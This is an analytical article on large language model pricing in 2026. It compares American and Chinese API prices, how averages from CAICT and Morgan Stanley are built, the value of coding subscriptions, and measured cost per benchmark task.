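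Press reports suggested that competition from Chinese models may have prompted OpenAI's price cuts. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that cuts usually come months after a launch, and that cheap Chinese models with open weights had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Ars Technica described customers from Silicon Valley to Europe switching to Moonshot and DeepSeek. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode* gave the same explanation in its headline.

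OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one account. CodeSOTA found that Western models there cost an average of $2.53 per million tokens in the week to 11 June, compared with $0.25 for Chinese models, which handled 59% of the tokens. Companies were also trying to spend less on AI overall. ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) described firms that first capped what staff could spend and then moved work to cheaper models.

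But OpenAI did not mention Chinese companies in its announcement, and they weren't the only ones charging less. Meta's Muse Spark was already cheaper for output than Luna in mid-July. The prices that OpenAI and Anthropic settled on also match each other remarkably well:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Input / output, $ per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5 | 10 / 50 |
| Middle | GPT-6 Sol | Sonnet 5.5 | 2 / 10 |
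| Cheapest | GPT-6 Luna | Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 / 0.50 |

The two American companies were evidently watching each other's prices, since they have different models and hardware contracts and would be unlikely to arrive at the same six numbers independently. Chinese competition may explain why the lowest tier fell so far, as Alibaba and Zhipu were already charging $0.50 or less for output in August, but the exact prices look like the result of competition between the two American companies.

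### Cheap US models after the cuts

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, lists the price as $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts up to 100,000 tokens, and five times as much for longer prompts. GPT-6 Luna has the same basic price. In November OpenAI still offered it at $0.05 and $0.25 in Flex, a half-price mode, which implies that the standard price hadn't changed. For prompts above 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50%.

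Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is much more expensive. It costs $0.75 and $3.75 until the end of 2026, after which both prices double, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, scored it level with GPT-5.6 Sol running at slightly less than full effort. Despite its name, it is a class above Flash models in ability, so it doesn't really compete with Alibaba's model on price.

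The next table shows the cost of a million tokens of agent use, a million tokens of one-off requests, and a thousand long requests with 300,000 input and 2,000 output tokens each. The first two use the same mixes as before. The table leaves out charges for storing text in a cache.

| Dollars | Input / output price | Agent | One-off requests | 1,000 long requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Beijing price | 0.12 / 0.40 | 0.021 | 0.15 | 36 |
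| Qwen3.8-Flash, Singapore price | 0.15 / 0.47 | 0.024 | 0.18 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 / 0.50 | 0.017 | 0.14 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 / 0.50 | 0.017 | 0.14 | 155 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 / 3.75 | 0.128 | 1.05 | 233 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 0.15 / 0.59 | 0.012 | 0.19 | 45 |

GPT-6 Luna and Haiku 5.5 are now slightly cheaper than Qwen3.8-Flash for one-off requests and about a fifth cheaper for agents. Qwen3.8-Flash is still cheaper for output and for very long prompts. By the price comparison Alibaba used, the two American models cost 2% as much as Opus 4.6 for both input and output. Anthropic makes both Haiku 5.5 and Opus 4.6.

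Luna's price advantage is larger for customers who need their data to stay in one region. OpenAI adds 10% for this, which brings Luna to $0.11 for input and $0.55 for output. Alibaba adds 37% for input and 27% for output.

The fifty-step agent described earlier passes Haiku's 100,000-token threshold at its 47th request, and from then on every token costs five times as much. The last four requests account for almost 40% of the task's $0.075 cost on Haiku. The same task costs $0.064 on Qwen3.8-Flash and $0.052 on GPT-6 Luna. A developer could avoid the higher rate by having the agent summarise its context before it reaches the threshold.

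*硅谷AI杀疯了，DeepSeek们的性价比还剩多少？*, an October TMTPost article on how much of the Chinese price advantage was left, reported that Haiku 5.5 undercuts even DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4.1 Flash. This is true for fresh input and output, but DeepSeek charges $0.003 for cache hits and Anthropic about $0.01, so DeepSeek remains the cheapest option for an agent that can run outside Chinese office hours.

The price gap has also closed among more expensive models. Moonshot's flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs about $1.91 for input and $10 for output, about the same as GPT-6.2 Sol and Sonnet 5.5. Only the top American models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, still cost several times as much as the most expensive Chinese flagship.

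### What a subscription buys at list prices

Many developers don't pay list prices. They pay a fixed monthly fee for a coding plan, which lets them use a company's models up to certain limits. In *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, calculated how much usage these plans include.

The companies don't publish the limits in tokens. Subscribers see only the percentage of their allowance they have used over five hours and over seven days. Megalaa and colleagues sent each model many requests designed to use mostly one kind of token, such as fresh input or output, and recorded how much the percentage rose. They repeated this for every kind of token to measure how much of the allowance each one uses.

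According to TMTPost, they then based a typical mix of tokens on SemiAnalysis's own agent use in September, about 96.6% of which was cache reads (input billed as cache hits). Finally, they calculated what a full month's allowance of tokens would cost at each company's API rates. The table combines results reported by TMTPost and Parekh.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Model | Value at API prices | Multiple of the fee |
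|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | Sonnet 5.5 | $12,529 | 62.6 |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | Opus 5.5 | $11,726 | 58.6 |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | Fable 5.1 | $2,485 | 12.4 |
| ChatGPT Pro | $200 | GPT-6 Astra | $2,897 | 14.5 |
| MiniMax Token Ultra | $132 | MiniMax-M3 | $3,088 | 23.4 |
| Zhipu GLM Coding Max | $168 | GLM | about $1,950 | 11.6 |
| Kimi Code Ultra | $199 | Kimi | about $1,330 | 6.7 |

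TMTPost concluded that Anthropic subsidises Claude subscribers far more than the Chinese companies subsidise theirs. Anthropic stands out only for its middle models, however, and the figures don't show a general American advantage. Parekh reported that Opus 5.5 offers about five times the value of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on comparable plans, which implies that Sol subscribers get usage worth roughly 12 times their fee. That multiple is about the same as Zhipu's and half of MiniMax's.

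Nor do the multiples measure a subsidy. A subsidy is the amount by which the cost of serving a customer exceeds what the customer pays, and a list price is not a cost. It includes the company's margin. If $m$ is the gross margin on API sales, the share of the price left after paying to serve the tokens, then

$$\text{cost of serving} = (1 - m) \times \text{value at API prices}$$

*The Subsidized AGI Economy* (Cuofano, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis assumed a 75% margin in an earlier version of the study, in June. With that margin, a subscriber who used the entire Sonnet allowance would cost Anthropic about $3,130 a month, or 16 times the fee. According to a later report, *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (许), the firm's analysts put API margins above 85%. At 85%, the cost would be about $1,880, or 9 times the fee. Anthropic would lose money on that subscriber at either margin, but much less than the factor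 of 62.6 suggests.

The margin also affects comparisons between companies. If Anthropic's margin is 85% and MiniMax's is 60%, both spend about $9.40 per dollar of fees to serve a customer who uses their full allowance, even though Anthropic's multiple is nearly three times MiniMax's. A company with low list prices and thin margins will look ungenerous by this measure even if it spends a lot on its subscribers.

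The measure can also mislead when list prices change. Parekh noted that the dollar value of OpenAI's plans fell when the company lowered the price of Sol with GPT-6.1, because the token limits stayed the same. Subscribers could still use as many tokens as before, and the price cut didn't make those tokens cheaper to serve.

Few subscribers use their full allowance, either. At a 75% margin, Anthropic breaks even on the $200 plan if subscribers use about 6% of the Sonnet allowance on average. At an 85% margin, the break-even point is about 11%. 许 reported a break-even point of 5% to 10%, which fits the 75% margin better. Hardly anyone on a $200 plan would otherwise have bought $12,529 of API use, so the difference isn't lost revenue.

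The study is more useful for working out what a heavy user pays per token. On the agent mix above, with cache hits at a tenth of the input price, Sonnet 5.5 costs $0.34 per million tokens at list prices. Dividing that by 62.6 gives about half a cent, compared with 2.1 cents for Qwen3.8-Flash through Alibaba's API. A developer who uses more than about a quarter of the Claude allowance therefore pays less per token for Sonnet 5.5 than for Qwen3.8-Flash, even though Sonnet's list price is much higher. This works for a person writing code, but not for a company building a model into its own product. In April Anthropic stopped letting heavy users run other companies' agent software on its flat-rate plans, so they have to pay by the token.

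## Average prices in China from 2024 to 2026

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Flash at 1 yuan per million input tokens, the price DeepSeek set in May 2024 for DeepSeek-V2, its main model at the time. DeepSeek's move started a price war that lasted more than two years, according to TMTPost. Average prices in China still rose, and two widely quoted averages were 80% and 98% higher in 2026 than in 2025. These averages are probably accurate for list prices, but they depend on which models companies release, and Chinese companies released much larger and more expensive models in 2026.

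### The price war up to July 2026

ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu responded to DeepSeek in the space of a week. According to *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024), ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, charged 0.8 yuan per million tokens for its best model, Doubao Pro, and claimed that this was 99% below the industry average for business customers. Alibaba then cut some Qwen prices by up to 97%, and hours later Baidu made two of its lighter models free for businesses. iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition and AI company, cut its price the next day but still charged 21 yuan per million input tokens, 26 times ByteDance's price.

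Qwen3.8-Flash therefore launched at DeepSeek's 2024 input price and moved the next day to ByteDance's 2024 price. The usual price of uncached input on a cheap model had hardly changed in 27 months. In 2024, however, these were the prices of the companies' best models, so what customers got for the money had changed a lot.

The cuts continued in 2025. In February Baidu announced that its chatbot would be free from April, and in March it priced the API for its new model, Ernie 4.5, at a hundredth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4.5. The research firm Gartner's *中国大语言模型启动价格战* (2024) had predicted that lower prices would have very limited short-term effects because companies had few ways to deploy the models and were still at an early stage of using them.

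In 2026 prices went both ways, sometimes in the same month:

| 2026 | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| February | Zhipu | 30% rise alongside GLM-5, apparently on its coding plan |
| April | Alibaba | Qwen3.6-Flash at six times its predecessor's input price |
| May | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5 models down by up to 99% |
| May to June | DeepSeek, Tencent Cloud | API price cuts |
| June | MiniMax | M3 at twice the price of M2.7 |
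| July | Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Flash back down to the February input price for short prompts |
| July | Moonshot | Kimi K3 at 100 yuan for output, the highest price in China |

The Zhipu price increase is from TrendForce's *Rising Costs and Demand Drive China's LLM Price Jump* (2026). It was the first of three increases that year, which Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described as a return to normal commercial value. The DeepSeek and Tencent price cuts are from Securities Daily's *技术突破驱动成本下降* (2026), which reported cuts of over 90% on several mainstream models.

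DeepSeek's flagship, V4-Pro, cost 6 yuan for output before the company raised its prices in August. Token Plan lists the model at 24 yuan for output, probably the launch price, so DeepSeek seems to have cut the price by about three quarters before raising it.

Commentators disagreed about the direction of prices. *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China's AI Rivals to Slash Prices* (Jungco, 2026) treated MiniMax's M3 as part of the response to DeepSeek's low prices because MiniMax sold it with cheap subscriptions, although its price per token had doubled. At the end of June, *Token"降价潮"将席卷全球* (宋 and 温, 2026) described a market in which cloud companies had raised API prices together at the start of the year and then cut them steeply. It cited a JPMorgan forecast that token prices would fall more than 40% further within twelve months. Six weeks later, analysts at Morgan Stanley argued that Chinese prices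 were rising.

### What CAICT's average measures

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, published its average price for Chinese models on 23 October 2026, in a report on the performance of AI services based on monitoring from January to August. The average was 13.46 yuan per million tokens in 2026, up from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025, according to 凤凰网科技's *一天烧掉500万亿词元，价格还涨了近一倍* (2026). Typical foreign models released in 2026 averaged about 117.8 yuan. TMTPost gave 13.46 yuan as the average for the first half of the year, but the monitoring also covered July and August, when Moonshot and Alibaba released their most expensive models.

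CAICT calls these prices "normalised". The Paper's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显* (2026) explains this as converting different companies' billing methods to a common basis, without giving the formula. Two older figures make it possible to work out a likely one. BestHub's *2025 Large Model Service Performance Report*, which appears to summarise CAICT's previous edition, gives single prices of 33.7 yuan for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 70 yuan for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 for input and $14 for output, and Opus 4.5 cost $5 and $25. If $w$ is the weight on input and $r$ is the exchange rate, then

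$$r\,[1.75w + 14(1-w)] = 33.7 \qquad r\,[5w + 25(1-w)] = 70$$

The solution is $w \approx 0.75$ and $r \approx 7.0$. These numbers are so round that, if the figures are CAICT's own, it almost certainly used three parts input to one part output and an exchange rate of 7 yuan to the dollar. CAICT may have changed the formula for 2026, but the rest of this section assumes that it didn't.

By this formula Qwen3.8-Flash cost 1.50 yuan at launch and costs 1.28 yuan after the cut, less than a tenth of the Chinese average.

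TMTPost noted that CAICT's average uses the price quoted when a model is released, not what customers are billed. Later changes to a model's price, such as Xiaomi's cut of up to 99% and DeepSeek's August increase, would therefore not have affected the average. If CAICT counted Qwen3.8-Flash, it used the prices of 1 and 3 yuan that Alibaba charged for less than a day.

CAICT's sample may be small, although its monitoring platform covers over 100 models on more than 30 platforms, according to 经济参考报's *全国首个Token服务性能监测平台发布* (2026). CAICT reported that 47.8% of the models in its study could handle a million tokens of context and that 95.7% could handle at least 200,000. The smallest sample that gives both percentages is 23 models, with 11 and 22 meeting the two thresholds, but a sample of 46 would also work.

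Suppose the Chinese average covers about 20 models. Kimi K3 cost roughly 40 yuan on the three-to-one formula, judging from its output price and the size of the later cut. Including it would have raised the average by about 1.4 yuan, a fifth of the increase since 2025. Adding Qwen3.8-Flash to the same 20 models would lower the average by less than 0.6 yuan, and even a free model would lower it by only 0.64. Expensive models can move a simple average more than cheap ones because their prices can be many times the average, while no price can fall below zero.

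The average for foreign models, 117.8 yuan, has a related problem. It is well above the 70 yuan that an Opus-priced model costs on this formula, so CAICT's "typical" foreign models must have been mostly the most expensive ones. GPT-5.6 Luna costs about 3 yuan on the same formula after OpenAI's July price cut. The ninefold gap between the Chinese and foreign averages is therefore not a good guide for someone who wants a cheap model.

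### Morgan Stanley's average and the effect of weighting

Morgan Stanley averaged only the output prices of eight companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, MiniMax, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek). The average rose from about 12.2 yuan per million tokens in the first quarter of 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026, Wallstreetcn reported. Wallstreetcn's summary doesn't explain how the analysts weighted the companies or their models.

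Neither average seems to include the largest price cut of the year, because Xiaomi isn't among the eight and CAICT uses launch prices. Morgan Stanley's figure ends in June, before Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's price increase, so prices must already have been rising.

The two averages agree quite well after adjusting for the difference in method. For many models, output costs about three times as much as input, so the three-to-one formula gives about half the output price. Morgan Stanley's 12.2 and 21.9 yuan therefore correspond to about 6 and 11 yuan, fairly near CAICT's 6.8 and 13.46. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both organisations used published prices from largely the same companies.

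Neither average accounts for cache hits. Artificial Analysis includes them by weighting cached input, fresh input and output 7:2:1, according to its price chart in *InclusionAI*. The table applies all three methods to the same models.

| Yuan per million tokens | Output only | 3 input : 1 output | 7 cached : 2 fresh : 1 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash before 17 August | 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.41 |
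| Qwen3.8-Flash at launch | 3.0 | 1.50 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash after the cut | 2.7 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash off-peak from 17 August | 4.5 | 2.25 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro off-peak from 17 August | 13.5 | 6.75 | 2.36 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 36.0 | 18.00 | about 7.1 |
| Published average | 21.9 (Morgan Stanley) | 13.46 (CAICT) | – |

The figure for Qwen3.8-Max assumes that a cache hit costs an eighth of the input price, as it does in the dollar price list. The models rank in the same order in every column, but a customer who reuses most of its input pays well under half the price given by the three-to-one formula.

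Customers also buy more of some models than others. CodeSOTA's June average for Chinese models on OpenRouter was $0.25 per million tokens, or about 1.7 yuan, an eighth of CAICT's figure. The two aren't strictly comparable, since OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers looking for a good deal and CodeSOTA's mix of tokens may differ. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most Chinese tokens come from models priced far below CAICT's average.

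LM Market Cap's *成本趋势*, a worldwide price tracker, shows the same imbalance. In mid-February 2026, the mean output price of all paid models was $9.26 per million tokens, while the median was $1.20, because a minority of expensive models raised the mean.

### How an average can rise while capability gets cheaper

Imagine a market with two models each year, one flagship and one cheap model. A test gives each model a score for ability.

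| | Flagship | Cheap model | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | score 40, 10 yuan | score 20, 2 yuan | 6 yuan |
| Year 2 | score 60, 20 yuan | score 40, 4 yuan | 12 yuan |

The average price doubles, and so does the price of each type of model. But a customer who needs a model with a score of 40 has to buy the flagship for 10 yuan in the first year and can use the cheap model for 4 yuan in the second, which is 60% less.

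The average price people pay can also fall. If they buy equal amounts of both models in the first year, they pay an average of 6 yuan per million tokens. If the cheap model makes up 90% of their use in the second year, they pay an average of 5.6 yuan. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the doubling in CAICT's average without anyone having to pay more for the same thing.

Some customers can end up worse off. A customer who needed only a score of 20 paid 2 yuan in the first year. If the seller withdraws the old model, that customer has to pay 4 yuan for a model with more ability than it needs. This is a risk in China, where DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1 Flash in September and stopped selling the older model.

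CAICT's own measurements show that the speed of the service has changed as well as the models' ability. Chinese models produced an average of 78 tokens per second in August 2026, up from 38 in 2025, but the average wait for a reply to begin rose from 0.78 to 1.26 seconds. CAICT attributed the longer wait to larger models, longer contexts and heavier use.

王 (2026), deputy chief engineer of CAICT's AI institute, writes in *词元该如何定价？* that the number of tokens in the same sentence can differ severalfold between models. The institute's director, Wei Kai, told 宋 and 温 that some expensive models use so few tokens on a task that they may not cost more for the intelligence they deliver. Both evidently think that the same price per token can buy different amounts of work.

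### Prices at a fixed level of capability

The best-known research on the price of a fixed level of capability is from Epoch AI, an American research group. In March 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch measured how fast the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given benchmark score fell over time. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell about 40-fold per year. Across different benchmarks and scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The fastest declines had begun only in 2024, so they may not have continued. The study also covered models worldwide, not just Chinese ones.

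Alibaba's own range gives a more recent, much rougher comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Alibaba Cloud* scores the company's models on an index that combines several tests of ability:

| Model | Index score | Input / output price, yuan | 3:1 price, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 29 | 0.8 / 2.7 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, September version | 34 | 12 / 36 | 18 |
| Qwen4-Max | 43 | 10 / 30 | 15 |

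Artificial Analysis lists the cheapest model under the name of the published weights, but its price of $0.09 on a seven-to-two-to-one mix matches Alibaba's overseas price for the hosted Qwen3.8-Flash. The table therefore uses the hosted model's Beijing price.

Between September and November Alibaba raised the score of its best model from 34 to 43 and lowered the price by a sixth. Qwen3.8-Flash scores five points lower than Qwen3.8-Max and costs about a fourteenth as much on the three-to-one formula. Alibaba said Flash performs like its mid-range Qwen3.7-Plus, which cost 3.5 yuan on the same formula, or 2.8 yuan with the temporary discount. If that is right, the price of that level of ability fell by 64% in one release, or by 54% from the discounted price.

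The fall is steeper when models from different companies are compared. TMTPost reported that Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55, which was 11 points above K3 and puts K3 at 44. In July a model at that level cost 100 yuan for output. By mid-November Qwen4-Max offered nearly the same score for 30 yuan, 70% less. This comparison assumes that Artificial Analysis used the same version of its index for both models.

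That 70% probably overstates how fast the cheapest price fell, because Epoch's method would use the cheapest model at each date, and K3 was the most expensive in China. Developers put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in the same class as K3, according to TMTPost, and GLM-5.3's output already cost about 30 yuan in late August. So most of the decline may have happened within weeks of K3's release, or K3 may have been expensive for its ability. These comparisons indicate that capability got cheaper during 2026, but there are too few to estimate a reliable annual rate for China.

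### Morgan Stanley's argument that the price war was ending

Morgan Stanley analysts Gary Yu and Lydia Lin published their note on 9 August, the day after DeepSeek announced that it would raise prices sharply. They saw the announcement as a sign of better pricing discipline across the industry. They thought DeepSeek could charge more because demand for its V4 models was strong, and that it needed to balance market share against profit margins to keep paying for research. They also thought that using more Chinese chips might have made the models more expensive to run.

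The analysts argued that low prices give a company little lasting protection, because a competitor with a leading model can easily release a smaller, cheaper version, while a company with a middling model will struggle to build a leading one. They thought the better strategy was to build a stronger model, earn more from it and spend the money on the next one. They expected each new generation of Chinese models to cost more than the last.

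They also pointed to larger models and stricter licences for published weights. Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters and Qwen3.8-Max 2.4 trillion, while most Chinese open models earlier in the year had fewer than one trillion. Larger models cost more to train, so fewer companies can compete. Moonshot required any company with annual revenue above $20 million that hosts K3 for customers to sign a commercial agreement, which limits how far hosts can undercut Moonshot's own price for the model.

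The note also raised Morgan Stanley's price target for Zhipu's shares by 72%, which would be easier to justify if prices across the industry were rising. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but its supporting examples were all recent. Developers had reacted badly in June when MiniMax doubled its price with M3, though the analysts blamed this partly on the model's small size and weak coding.

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash 17 days after the note. One of the eight companies in Morgan Stanley's sample had undercut another and lowered its price again within a day, and DeepSeek then reversed part of its increase. At first sight, these cuts contradict the claim about discipline, because they suggest that the companies were still competing on price.

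But Qwen3.8-Flash also fits the asymmetry that Yu and Lin described, since Alibaba already had a flagship and used its position to release a cheap model below it. Alibaba also undercut V4-Flash just after V4-Flash's price had gone up. On the three-to-one formula, Qwen3.8-Flash still costs slightly more than V4-Flash did before the increase.

In the autumn, Moonshot and Alibaba both priced their new flagships below the old ones, contrary to the prediction that each generation would cost more. Morgan Stanley had expected MiniMax to show pricing power with a 2.7-trillion-parameter M3 Pro in September or October. In October, MiniMax released the low-priced M3.1 Flash, which is no larger than M3. Most other new models cost the same as their predecessors, which is more consistent with a pause in the price war than with a steady rise in prices.

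### Separate markets for cheap and expensive models

TMTPost offered a different explanation in November. It said that after prices reached their low in late 2025, cheap models stayed cheap while flagships became more expensive, which raised CAICT's average. If so, the price war could continue among Flash models even as Moonshot charged 100 yuan for K3's output.

A plausible reason for such a split is that the value a token creates varies widely with its use, which leads sellers to charge different prices for different types of work, as 欧阳 and 黄 (2026) argued in *词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略*. Price matters much more to a company sorting millions of customer messages than to one checking a contract, which may care little whether the model costs 1 yuan or 15. In *エージェント化が迫る AI コストの二極化*, 新田 and 田邉 (2026) of the Daiwa Institute of Research, a Japanese economic research firm, described a similar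 division outside China, with free or cheap chat at one end and expensive, usage-based billing for advanced models and automation at the other.

Alibaba's Flash prices don't quite fit the idea that cheap models stayed cheap. For short prompts, the three-to-one price went from 0.65 yuan in February to 2.70 in April, 0.35 in July and 1.28 after the August cut, which is almost double the February price. DeepSeek's cheap model also costs more than before August, at 1.75 yuan off-peak compared with 1.25. These increases are small next to the 6.66 yuan rise in the average, so TMTPost can still be right that flagships account for nearly all of it.

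Prices also rose at both levels worldwide. In LM Market Cap's *价格收敛指数(PCI)*, the median output price of the ten strongest models rose by 84% over 32 weeks of 2026, from $10.30 to $19.00. In the tracker's "everyday" tier, the median rose by about 95%, from $0.78 to $1.52. However, that tier includes every paid coding model with an output price below $50, so the increase may come from more mid-priced models entering the tier rather than from cheap models becoming more expensive.

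These are separate markets only if customers would not switch between them, and Qwen3.8-Flash probably makes switching easier. It scores 29 and the flagship scores 34, so a customer has to value those five points highly to pay about 14 times as much. Customers with easy work can switch to the cheaper model, and Alibaba can keep the rest on the flagship only by making it clearly better or cheaper. Alibaba did both with Qwen4-Max, although competition from Moonshot and the American companies could equally explain the improvement and the lower price.

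K3 sold well enough at 100 yuan that Moonshot's annualised revenue more than tripled between June and September, according to media reports cited by TMTPost. No Flash model came near K3's score, so its buyers had no cheap substitute, and a price war among Flash models would have made little difference to them. Moonshot still lowered the price to 68 yuan three months later with K3.1 Pro, a better model.

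## The measured cost of completing a task

In September 2026 Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had a lower output price than its closest rivals from DeepSeek, Zhipu and OpenAI, but it cost more than any of them to complete a typical benchmark task because it reads and writes so many tokens. This matters most to customers who run agents, because the number of tokens an agent uses depends largely on how the model works.

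### The method

Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing the average cost, time and number of output tokens per task in June. The firm gives every model the same tasks, and the results also make up its Intelligence Index, the ability score quoted in the previous section. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, it multiplies the tokens of each type by their price and averages the results across its benchmarks:

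$$\text{cost per task} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{C_i}{N_i}$$

Here $C_i$ is the cost of running benchmark $i$, $N_i$ is the number of tasks in it and $w_i$ is its weight in the index.

The weights have a large effect because some tasks are far longer than others. In the current version, one benchmark has 3,000 short factual questions. Another, AA-Briefcase, has 91 business assignments, and an agent can take up to 500 turns on each. Each benchmark counts for 15% of the index. An assignment must cost far more than a question, so the average cost mostly reflects long agent tasks.

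The token counts come from the providers. For cache hits, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses live measurements of each model's typical hit rate instead of the rate during the test. A model's cost per task can therefore change without a new test if its price or typical hit rate changes.

### Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Claude Sonnet 5

The September figures below are from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. They use Alibaba's overseas prices.

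| | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Claude Sonnet 5, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Index score | 40 | 32 |
| Input price, $ per million | 0.15 | 2.00 |
| Cache-hit price, $ per million | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Output price, $ per million | 0.47 | 10.00 |
| Output tokens per task | 108,000 | 44,000 |
| Reasoning tokens among them | 72,000 | 28,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.37 | $1.79 |
| Time per task | 1,455 seconds | 434 seconds |

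Qwen's output price is 21 times lower, but a task costs only about 5 times less. Part of the reason is that Qwen writes two and a half times as much. The output for one task costs:

$$\text{Qwen: } 0.108 \times \$0.47 = \$0.05 \qquad \text{Sonnet: } 0.044 \times \$10 = \$0.44$$

That is a ninefold difference. The rest of the bill is for input, which cost about $0.32 for Qwen and $1.35 for Sonnet, only about four times as much. Qwen's prices for fresh and cached input are 12 to 13 times lower than Sonnet's, so it must have read roughly three times as many tokens or had a smaller share of cache hits. Output makes up only 14% of Qwen's bill, so the headline output price is a poor guide to the cost of the task.

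An agent's input grows faster than its number of steps because it rereads the earlier text at each step. According to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*, Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, took 64 steps per task on a test of professional work, compared with 14 for its predecessor, and its input grew 15-fold. If every step adds the same amount of text, the total reread over $n$ steps is proportional to $n(n-1)/2$, which is 22 times as large for 64 steps as for 14. The input from rereading the opening instructions grows only in proportion to the number of steps, which would explain why the actual increase was smaller.

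Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* lists about one output token per hundred input tokens on a later version of the tests, close to the 1% assumed for the agent bills in earlier sections. If Flash-Next had the same ratio in September, it processed about 10 million input tokens per task, roughly 90% of them cache hits.

The extra tokens probably helped. Qwen's largest leads were on agent tests, where it scored 56% to Sonnet's 32% on business software and 25% to 5% on hard tasks in a computer terminal. Sonnet did better on scientific coding and physics. But Sonnet 5 was easy to beat on price, since its output price was 20 times that of Zhipu's Flash model. Artificial Analysis also ran Sonnet at high effort, which may not be its best setting.

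### Cheap rivals on the same tests

The next table compares models on version 4.3 of the index, though the V4.1 Flash result uses a minor revision, 4.3.2. The figures come from three Artificial Analysis sources: its announcement of version 4.3, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max)とGLM-5.3 (Max)* and *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. DeepSeek's costs are based on its peak prices, so its off-peak costs are half as much.

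| Model | Index score | Output price, $ per million | Cost per task, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 40 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 39 | 1.20 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 39 | 0.60 | about 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum effort | 38 | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, peak | 35 | 1.32 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, off-peak | 35 | 0.66 | about 0.11 |

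GLM-5.3-Flash scored two points higher than Qwen3.8-Flash and cost about a third less per task, even though Zhipu's prices are no lower than Alibaba's. Zhipu charges the same as Alibaba's overseas price for fresh input and slightly more for output. Eden AI's *GLM-5.3-Flash Benchmark vs Gemini, DeepSeek & GPT-5.6* gives an 83% discount for cache hits, which brings their price to about $0.026, compared with Alibaba's $0.016. GLM must therefore have used fewer tokens or had more cache hits.

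DeepSeek's advantage comes from the low cost of rereading input. At peak prices, V4.1 Flash's output costs $0.11 per task, twice as much as Flash-Next's, but its input costs about $0.16, half as much as Flash-Next's. Flash-Next would be about 5% cheaper than V4.1 Flash at peak if both models used the earlier agent mix at the dollar prices in these tests. It was 37% more expensive in the tests, so the two models used different numbers or mixes of tokens.

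At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the Beijing price would lower Flash-Next's cost to between $0.29 and $0.34 per task, depending on the mix of tokens. That is still more than the cost per task of GLM-5.3-Flash, Luna or either DeepSeek model.

GPT-6 Luna costs about half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Luna, so a task would cost about $0.09 if it used the same number of tokens. A similar estimate for Claude Haiku 5.5 would depend on how much of each task is billed at Anthropic's higher rate for long prompts.

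Alibaba's smaller model, Qwen3.8 27B, scored 34 and cost $0.82 per task, more than twice as much as Flash-Next. The Flash model was therefore good value within Alibaba's own range, even though rivals completed the tasks for less.

### Changes to the tests

Costs per task are comparable only within one version of the index. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2, which dropped a set of science questions that had become too easy and added AA-Briefcase and a test on long professional documents. Version 4.3 added harder terminal tasks and automated office work, and version 5 added tasks on software projects and scientific research. Each change made the average task longer and more expensive.

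| Dollars per task | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, old price | 0.03 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, new price | 0.11 | 0.22 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.18 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.09 | 0.25 | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | – | 0.82 | 3.53 |

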